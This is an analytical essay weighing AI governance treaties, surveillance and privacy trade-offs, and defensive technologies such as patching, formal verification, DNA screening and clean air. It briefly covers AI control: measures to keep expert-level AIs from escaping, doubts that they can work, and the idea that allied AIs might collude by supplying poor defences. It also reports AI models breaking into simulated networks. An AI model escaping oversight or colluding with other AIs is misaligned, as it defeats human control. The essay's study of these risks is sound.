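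The covert-project estimate starts with the number of chips China could divert in the year before the deal. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the authors' range as 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, and their median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That median is about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The authors then model how quickly a project of that size could improve its AI, allowing for the chance that someone discovers it. They expect the project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and to struggle to use legally available expert-level AIs for its research because monitors would be watching what people asked them to do.

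Alexander says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection, which is a much stronger claim than the same figure for the world's chips would be. If China has about a tenth of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a hidden stock equal to 0.75% of the world's total would be 7.5% of China's.

Past smuggling also suggests caution. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3% of the world's AI compute, twice the top of the authors' range. The comparison is imperfect because no foreign auditors were looking for those chips, and the treaty would let auditors trace some of them afterwards. But the authors' range depends on the United States carrying out the plan competently, and its record on export controls is poor.

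The estimate depends even more on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a project with a thirtieth of the old laboratories' compute could match their training runs in about three years. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho thinks most likely, it would take a year and a half. The gap would last ten years only if the improvement available to the project were no more than about 1.4-fold a year. That limit may be somewhat higher, because TED-AI is more advanced than anything those laboratories had built.

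Holding progress to that rate would be a great achievement for a regulator. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how a regulator might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that seems to make its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, a quarter of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time they have contacted their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The reader doubts that regulation could slow progress by more than half. On a logarithmic scale, half of a threefold yearly improvement is about 1.7-fold, and at that rate the covert project would catch up with the old laboratories in about six years.

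Hidden chips also wear out. The same reader suggests that most would fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them. The authors say their team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still substantially uncertain, so 10% is best read as a rough guess that could easily be too high or too low.

### Why a political failure is more likely

If the deal begins in 2030, a 50% chance of political failure by 2040 implies a constant failure rate of about 7% a year, and the 10% chance of a successful covert project implies about 1% a year. If the two dangers are independent, the deal has a 45% chance of avoiding both. Better inspections that halved the chance of a successful covert project would raise this only to 47.5%, while halving the yearly rate of political failure would raise it to 64%.

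A covert project succeeds only if it diverts the chips, powers them secretly for years, keeps its staff quiet and makes enough progress with little compute. The treaty ends if just one government withdraws. Suppose three events during the decade, such as two American presidential elections and a change of leader in China, each carry a 20% chance of withdrawal. The chance of at least one withdrawal is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Those numbers are invented, but they show how an ordinary risk at each change of leadership could produce the authors' figure.

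The record of arms control is consistent with a high figure. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last of them expire in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) says Russia and the United States have ignored, suspended, quit or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the last 20 years. Inspectors and satellites could reveal violations of these treaties but couldn't stop a government from leaving.

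Successful inspections can cause a political failure. If American inspectors discovered a secret Chinese data centre, the project would no longer count towards the 10%, but Washington might abandon the deal. The 50% figure is also broader, because it includes cases where the treaty still exists but has become much weaker.

The incentives to stay in the treaty may change too. The authors expect China to sign because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will think it is losing, because the American lead in models was only about eight months and China led in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. One author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That may help to get a treaty signed, but the lead could change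 more than once over ten years, and whichever country was ahead might be tempted to leave.

Each country's power to destroy the other's computers is supposed to discourage withdrawal from the treaty. 1a3orn objects that a country could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than the US economy did, China might gain from a confrontation in which both countries lost theirs. The warning signs would also be less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI was running out of control. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that a false alarm could tempt a government to strike first because its data centres abroad, such as one in Mongolia, couldn't survive an attack and retaliate later as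 nuclear submarines can.

### What happens if the deal collapses

A failed treaty might be more dangerous than no treaty. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the chips that would accumulate under the deal "dry tinder". The two countries would keep adding compute while limiting the research they did with it. If the deal broke down, laboratories could suddenly put all of that compute toward building superintelligence, and progress might be faster than if nobody had slowed it.

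The authors prefer growth in compute to better algorithms because a government can destroy chips. Their remedy therefore depends on the US and China destroying those chips while the treaty is falling apart. The review argues instead that researchers would have learned a good deal about safety by the time the treaty collapsed, which might outweigh the danger from faster progress. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how long the treaty lasts. A treaty that collapsed after two years would have produced little safety research, but it would also have added fewer chips than a longer one.

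The reader who imagined the Indian company's paper would prefer an agreement to dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If that agreement failed, the reader argued, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and the countries could use that time to negotiate again. An author agreed that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but pointed out that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be much more valuable if few other chips existed.

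The 10% and 50% figures don't include the chance that the treaty holds, with no hidden chips anywhere, but the expert-level AIs in the legal data centres escape human control. To prevent this, the plan would limit the data centres' connections so severely that copying a model's weights out would take decades, search people for storage devices as they leave, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor each system. Critics doubt that people could control millions of such systems for years. If they are right, the treaty's overall chance of success is below 45%, even with the authors' other assumptions.

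### Who could read what people ask an AI

1a3orn's main objection to the plan's coerciveness is that the taps would give governments physical access to nearly all AI activity. In the plan's forecast, most of the economy runs on AI by the 2030s. People would use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so whoever could read that traffic could follow almost everything that mattered. With no new open-weight models, nobody could avoid the monitoring by running an up-to-date model at home.

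The plan includes a privacy guarantee called zero data retention, under which a company keeps no record of a user's questions or the answers. But 1a3orn points out that the guarantee covers very little computing. Worldwide, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could run with full zero data retention, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. If the world used all three allowances, about one part in a million of its AI computing would have the full guarantee and 0.1% would have the weaker one. 1a3orn adds that the plan has elaborate ways to stop governments from leaving the treaty but nothing comparable to make them respect users' privacy.

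The technology could be less intrusive than this suggests. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the data centre's operator keeps the readable data and sends the inspector only signed fingerprints of it. The inspector later picks some at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a sealed computer that reveals only a result in an agreed format. A Chinese inspector could therefore check an American company's work without reading its customers' conversations.

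This arrangement protects data well against a foreign inspector but much less well against one's own government. The operator has to keep the readable data for as long as an inspector might ask for it, and the operator's own government could pass a law demanding a copy. For an ordinary American user, the US government would be a greater danger than a foreign inspector.

An author replied to 1a3orn that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how they used it. The author accepted that Plan S, a near-total shutdown of AI research, had a serious claim to being less worrying. The author also said Plan A would "still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private computing. This is a major concession, because those restrictions account for much of the plan's burden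 on ordinary people, and the case for including them is weak if they aren't necessary.

Another participant argued that any plan for managing AI while spreading power has a similar version that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and that those governments will prefer that version. The participant asked why China would agree to Plan A with privacy guarantees when it could have Plan A without them. The author accepted that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but said this was true of every proposal.

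### Who would settle a dispute

1a3orn also complains that the deal contains a detailed procedure for destroying computers but almost none for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that its models can learn new skills on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because nobody can test in advance for abilities a model acquires later, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban. The general rule is that methods are banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

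International agreements usually try to replace this kind of confrontation. The World Trade Organization has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. 1a3orn asked whether the plan, without such a procedure, is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but still considered research transparency and mutual deterrence a significant improvement on the present.

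An imperfect treaty may be better than none, but the lack of appeals and predictable rules makes this one more fragile and more coercive. A government that can't appeal a decision has more reason to leave, and a company that can't predict the rules depends on the goodwill of officials and the state of relations between Washington and Beijing.

### Chips and controlled substances

Alexander thinks critics are treating ordinary regulation as tyranny. He compares the chip rules with American law on controlled substances, which include potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers must register with the government and admit inspectors. Pharmacies must do the same, show that they can prevent theft, and enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply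 of Xanax costs $14 and few people think the system has made America a police state.

He distinguishes these rules from the ban on cocaine. Enforcing that ban led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels, so most of its harm to liberty was indirect. He argues that Plan A should look more like the Xanax rules because there are even fewer chip factories than drug factories and their owners are larger. He expects the plan to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation to about the 95th.

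His own list of real costs is short.

- The chip industry would face much stricter regulation.
- Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a time, until manufacturers redesigned it so that nobody could train AI on it.
- Nobody could train new open-weight models, though he suspects that rising costs would end most of them anyway.

The tax would matter only if production of phones and computers roughly doubled. Alexander cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

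The comparison is persuasive about the burden on factories and buyers, but much less so about the power to halt chips. No official, let alone a foreign one, can make every Xanax tablet in the country stop working in an afternoon. Alexander lists the power to halt chips among the plan's rules but not among its costs. Also, a pharmacy database records what medicine a person takes, whereas AI traffic could include legal advice, business plans and political strategy.

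The comparison might also fail as technology improves. Inspecting a data centre with 100,000 chips is like inspecting a drug factory. If a dangerous model needed only a few chips, inspection would be more like searching for cocaine, because anyone could hide the chips. Alexander accepts that a trustless deal would become impossible once academic hardware was enough for such a model, and that preventing this altogether could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". This is one reason he wants to finish the work within a decade or two.

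### Would the plan spread power or concentrate it?

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks the AI Futures Project worries too much about powerful companies and too little about powerful states. The group's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticism at length. He argues that the machinery of the state has enabled the worst abuses in history more often than commerce has. Network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would add to that machinery, and he says the verification system is designed to catch countries that break the deal "rather than prevent abuse".

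The authors reply that the American government already has this power, since it can inspect data centres, take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. In June, the government needed only a letter to stop Anthropic's release of two models, which supports their argument. They say that under Plan A, the public and foreign governments could see the same evidence as American officials, which would make it harder to punish a company in secret.

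They also expect more competitors, because published research and a shared ceiling on ability could let other companies catch up with the leader. They forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one. Without a deal, they think one company or government is likely to win the race and may end up accountable to nobody.

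One commenter called it disingenuous to say that the government could already do more, because a president who uses these powers loses political support and the courts may overrule him. This is a fair point, because latent power depends on what officials can do without penalty. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A treaty that made monitoring routine would let officials use similar powers without an emergency, a public quarrel or perhaps a court case. A member of the team later acknowledged that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a disadvantage for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

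Much of the dispute is about two kinds of power. The plan could well reduce the leading company's power over its rivals and the leading country's power over other countries, while increasing each government's power over its own citizens. A small country worried about American dominance might therefore gain from it, but a Chinese dissident, who already faces a government with few limits, would gain little from having more AI companies if all of them had to run on monitored chips.

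Alexander is less optimistic than the authors. He warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models and ignore the duty to publish research. He also doubts that foreign competitors would protect Americans from censorship, because foreign companies generally obey when the US government tells them to block American users. The measures that concentrate power are easier to adopt on their own than the measures that spread it, so a country could end up with the plan's restrictions on liberty and few of its benefits.

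### A stricter treaty

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a stricter draft agreement that aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, limit the size of training runs, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using safe existing AI systems.

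Alexander gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, so 16 of them cost $640,000. A university department or a small company could afford that, so the agreement would cover many organisations that don't intend to build a leading model. The low limit would also make the agreement last longer. If progress let developers use a hundred times fewer chips, a limit of 10,000 chips would fail much sooner than a limit of 16.

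The research ban also addresses this problem, since small clusters become dangerous only if somebody finds better algorithms. But to enforce it, officials would have to know what researchers were working on and perhaps what they told each other. The reviewer of Plan A expected that slowing research tenfold would require "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance, because the line between legitimate computer science and forbidden AI research would be unclear.

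When a reader urged the AI Futures Project to restrict the spread of research, one of its authors objected that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant raised a problem of trust. If Chinese and American officials jointly supervised secret research that produced a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know the algorithm and could each run it secretly on a small cluster. Publication would create a different problem by giving the algorithm to everyone with enough chips.

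### How the two treaties rate

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing it monitors | AI data centres, with limits on consumer devices only if production grows greatly | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research | Companies publish it, and regulators ban dangerous methods | Dangerous research is illegal |
| New AI abilities | Allowed up to a rising ceiling, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Halted until development is safe |
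| Fragility | Medium | Medium |
| Coerciveness | High | High |

Plan A rates medium for fragility because its authors give it an even chance of surviving until 2040, and nothing suggests it would probably fail within two years of starting. This assumes the verification equipment is ready, which Alexander says would take one to two years. MIRI's stricter draft should withstand technical change for longer, but it depends on the same two governments. It might also be harder to keep in force, because people would have to give up, indefinitely, the rapid economic growth that Plan A would allow and the share of it that Plan A would pay them.

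Plan A and MIRI's draft both rate high for coerciveness on several questions in the checklist. They restrict people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burden many people who have done nothing dangerous, and require extensive monitoring. Plan A gives officials wide discretion because it has no procedure for deciding what to ban, and MIRI's draft does because someone has to decide which research is dangerous. MIRI's draft is probably more coercive because it reaches smaller organisations and controls what people may study.

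Plan A would be considerably less coercive if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and extended the privacy guarantees, as the author's reply to 1a3orn allows. It would still rate high on coerciveness if either government could halt individual data centres, because a hostile president could use that power against opponents at home before a court could act. An all-or-nothing switch like Buterin's would largely avoid that danger, but each economy would still depend on a foreign rival's restraint.

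## Defensive technology and resilience

Treaties, licences and chip controls are meant to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Defensive technology is meant to protect people when those measures fail. A hospital with well-secured software is safer whether its attacker uses a stolen American model, a Chinese open-weight one or no AI at all.

### Buterin's d/acc programme

Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Like Andreessen, Buterin is enthusiastic about technology, but he wants people to choose which kinds to speed up. He calls his programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up defence more than attack.

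Buterin explains each part of the name by describing what goes wrong without it. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, attack stays easy, and someone can pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently. If they let a central authority run the defences, they are in danger whenever that authority is the threat. If they try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits, and anyone who ignores the slowdown gets ahead.

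The programme covers physical defence, defence against disease, cyber defence and protection against deception. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gives the satellite internet service Starlink as an example of physical defence.

Buterin wants safety that doesn't depend on good people or good AIs being in charge. For example, an air filter removes viruses whichever party governs, and a government can't use it to arrest people. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he says defences should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves".

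Who is in charge still matters in the most extreme case Buterin considers. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin thinks people could defend themselves, but only if the AI does not control local police and other physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that they need no defences.

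### The resilience programme and why governments neglect it

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures as part of resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft without restricting what anyone writes.

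They recommend three groups of policies however AI develops.

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press.
- Building up technical expertise in government and research on risks.
- Developing direct defences, including early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI.

They also support open models, more competition and a variety of regulators. These policies could reduce misuse but, they admit, could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

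Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience on the way American government works. Building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and utilities. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made all of this slow. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and doing so is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the business that created the risk.

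In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht suggests another motive: governments dislike giving up control of an important technology because they may never get it back. Leicht is writing about decentralized AI in general, so this explains reluctance over open models much better than it explains why hospital software goes unrepaired.

### Finding and patching flaws

For years, machines have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones crash it. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but defenders have become their main users, partly because a company has deeper access to its own systems than an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could help defenders in the same way.

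That advantage belongs mostly to companies that write software. Their customers still have to install each patch. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Eight weeks later, the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, because many computers still lacked the patch.

If 20% of the hospitals still exposed to a flaw installed the patch each month, 26% would remain exposed after six months. If only 10% installed it each month, 53% would. Open-weight models take roughly six months to match the hacking abilities of leading closed ones, so many hospitals would still be exposed when attackers got a model with no safeguards.

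Early access gives defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's cyber defence grants "important but insufficient". They want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often lack the capacity to defend themselves. Early access also gives power to whoever chooses the participants, and by July 2026 the American government was reportedly making some of those choices.

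A British test in December 2026 showed how quickly attackers' tools are improving. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

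Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the Institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-run company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

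Defenders can run the same attack on their own networks. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so testing 1,000 hospitals once would cost about $168,000 if their networks were similar. Fixing what the tests found would cost far more, and an attacker needs only one way in that the hospital missed.

Patching in a hurry can also cause glitches. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

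A single bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies can reduce this danger by testing an update on a few machines first, but until the rest receive it, they stay exposed to the attacks it is meant to stop.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program can't fail in a particular way. It used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can write the proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but recent results support part of it.

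Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software. OSS-Fuzz has tested more than 1,000 projects, so the proofs cover fewer than one in eight of them.

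Each of these proofs covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 test entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a library. The proofs assume a modelled computer with a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most servers and phones use other chips, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to them.

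Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof applies only to its own model of the software and its own specification. A proof that a login program never crashes doesn't show that the program keeps the wrong people out. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

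Small, widely used software is a sensible place to start formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends codebases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for adopting the verified version. It also recommends quicker measures for larger systems.

Buterin expects defence to win in the end because, if everyone has excellent tools for finding bugs, developers can find dangerous bugs before they release their code. He concedes that an attacker who gets such a tool first could do great harm in the short term, and that few security experts share his optimism.

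### Stopping an engineered disease

A terrorist with a virus's genetic sequence still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defenses on these requirements, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening requires the companies that make the DNA to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Members of the DNA synthesis industry's main screening group say they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But a terrorist can order from a company outside the group, or disguise an order. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them.

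Other defences slow a disease after it begins to spread. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that cleaner air from filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and stronger immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these rough guesses give an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would be just enough to stop even measles.

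The calculation assumes that everybody is protected. The table shows what happens if the 18-fold reduction applies to only some encounters. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other person.

| Share of encounters protected | Overall reduction in spread | New infections per case, if 3 without protection | New infections per case, if 15 without protection |
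|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 4.1-fold | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 9.7-fold | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The three measures together would therefore stop a moderately contagious virus even if a fifth of encounters remained unprotected. Clean air alone would not be enough, because cutting transmission fourfold in 80% of encounters still leaves 1.2 new infections per case. An extremely contagious virus requires almost complete coverage even with all three measures. Measles experiments in the 1940s illustrate the problem. Ultraviolet lamps in classrooms greatly reduced infections in some Philadelphia schools, but a later trial in rural New York had disappointing results, probably because the children also met on school buses.

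Building owners have to install the filters and lamps. Fitting out one room may take a day, but doing so across a whole country would take years. Germicidal lamps are still uncommon outside hospitals and laboratories.

Public health agencies can set up early detection much faster, because one sampler at a sewage plant covers everyone connected to it. Buterin wants systems that read all the genetic material in a sample, since standard PCR tests find only sequences that scientists already know. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak at a hundredth of the size gives an agency about 20 more days to respond.

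Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and an international coalition now aims to cut that time to 100 days. Manufacturing and distribution add to the delay. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Harms where attack is cheaper

One person might release a virus for a tiny fraction of what it costs to protect a country's buildings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better when it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

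Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover tiny armed drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules). He argues that imperfect defences can still deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose from a failed attack. This is plausible, but it applies much less to a terrorist who would be happy to kill a thousand people.

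### Is there enough time?

The objection to d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but most of the defences will arrive too late if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that. Governments would then also have to slow down dangerous AI, even if that upset powerful people.

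Buterin largely accepts this. He proposes liability to give people a reason to build defences sooner, with the hardware pause as a fallback. On this view, slowing AI is worthwhile mainly because it gives people time to build lasting defences.

He gave another answer in 2025, arguing that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, as *AI 2027* imagines, the second-strongest AI should be able to fit sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then.

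Kokotajlo doubts that the second-strongest AI will be able to help. He expects power to have become too concentrated by then, and thinks that a defending AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that attackers would also need years to build physical infrastructure, so a six-month gap might not be decisive. Another participant, Abram Demski, noted that if all the best AIs were secretly allied against people, they could supply poor defences.

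Buterin's answer therefore depends on someone having a trustworthy AI that is close to the leading one in capability. It also works better for software than for buildings, because AI has already made formal verification much faster, while people still have to install filters in buildings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected that even after COVID-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences against the next pandemic. That record supports Kapoor and Narayanan's account of weak government and suggests that more time won't be enough if nobody uses it.

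### When protection needs everyone to comply

A household that buys an air filter gets cleaner air whatever its neighbours do, so this kind of protection can be voluntary. DNA screening is different because an attacker can choose the least careful supplier, so one company's refusal to screen can defeat the others' efforts. Patching is in between because it protects both the computer's owner and other people whom an attacker might reach through that computer.

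A law could require every DNA company to screen its orders. This would rate low for coerciveness, because it would burden a small number of businesses, much as hygiene rules burden restaurants. But laboratories can increasingly buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Extending the rule to all of these machines would mean monitoring many honest researchers, which would raise the rating to medium.

A duty to install important patches within, say, 14 days would also be ordinary regulation, though a rigid deadline could cause more outages like those in November. Letting the government install the patches itself would be much more dangerous, because anyone who can update every computer in a country can also disable an opponent's. Such a power would rate high on coerciveness.

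Liability avoids such central control. Buterin would prefer to hold the users of AI liable, but they may be poor or anonymous, so he also considers holding liable the companies that develop models or offer them to the public. He suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give anyone who owns a computer or laboratory a reason to secure it.

The incentive is weak when the damage far exceeds what the owner can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI uses its computers to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers might then demand to monitor their customers.

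Narayanan and Kapoor add that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. Liability could also take money from the schools and hospitals that most need help with their defences, so grants would suit them better.

Pandemics are the hardest case. Buterin says that coercive social distancing and vaccine mandates during COVID-19 produced a political backlash that may last for decades. A mandate that increases protection in one pandemic can therefore reduce cooperation in the next. In his 2042 scenario, 60% of people voluntarily wear masks when a sensor detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. That is enough to end the outbreak, but only because widespread air filtering has already greatly reduced transmission.

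Building codes could provide much of that filtering without telling individuals what to do. They would apply to owners, as fire regulations do, and protect everyone who enters. Judging from the table, though, even 95% coverage would be too little for a disease as contagious as measles, and governments might be tempted to use compulsion again.

### How the defences rate

| Defence | Fragility | Coerciveness |
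|---|---|---|
| Patching by well-staffed companies | Medium | Low |
| Patching by schools, hospitals and small agencies | High | Low |
| Formally verified software | Low for the property proved | Low |
| Voluntary DNA screening | High | Low |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Medium | Low for companies, medium if it covers every laboratory |
| Clean air in buildings | Low | Low |
| Early detection and vaccines | Medium | Low if voluntary, medium or high with broad mandates |

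Patching in poorly staffed organisations rates high for fragility because many could still be exposed when attackers get open-weight models as capable as today's best. Compulsory DNA screening rates medium because buyers could still disguise orders or use foreign suppliers. Early detection and vaccines depend on budgets that governments tend to cut between pandemics.

Clean air gets the best ratings because a filter works against viruses nobody has seen before and gives its owner no power over anyone. But these ratings apply only to buildings that have the equipment, and most buildings still don't have it.

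## Why sturdier measures may need more coercion

An air filter protects people without giving anyone power over them, but some dangers may have no such defence. Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could reliably protect the world from those dangers. If so, some sturdy measures will have to be coercive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

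Bostrom's main example is an easy nuclear weapon. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but he imagines that anyone could make one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries, and he finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy a city.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the state of today's world, and he defines it by three features.

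- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most act largely out of self-interest, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
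|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction (Type 1) | Nuclear weapons made from household materials | Preventive policing everywhere, and global governance to make reluctant states do it |
| Powerful actors gain by using a destructive technology (Type 2a) | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would win | Global governance |
| Many people gain from acts that each do slight harm (Type 2b) | Global warming several times as severe as the real one | Global governance, and usually only ordinary law enforcement |
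| An invention has a hidden danger (Type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with the technology is careful |

A race to build superintelligent AI could give powerful actors bad incentives of this kind. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Bostrom considers several milder responses and finds that none works in general. He thinks ending invention almost everywhere would itself be an existential catastrophe. Speeding up protective inventions, as Buterin wants, gains time but fails if the protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. Restricting materials works only when they are scarce, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

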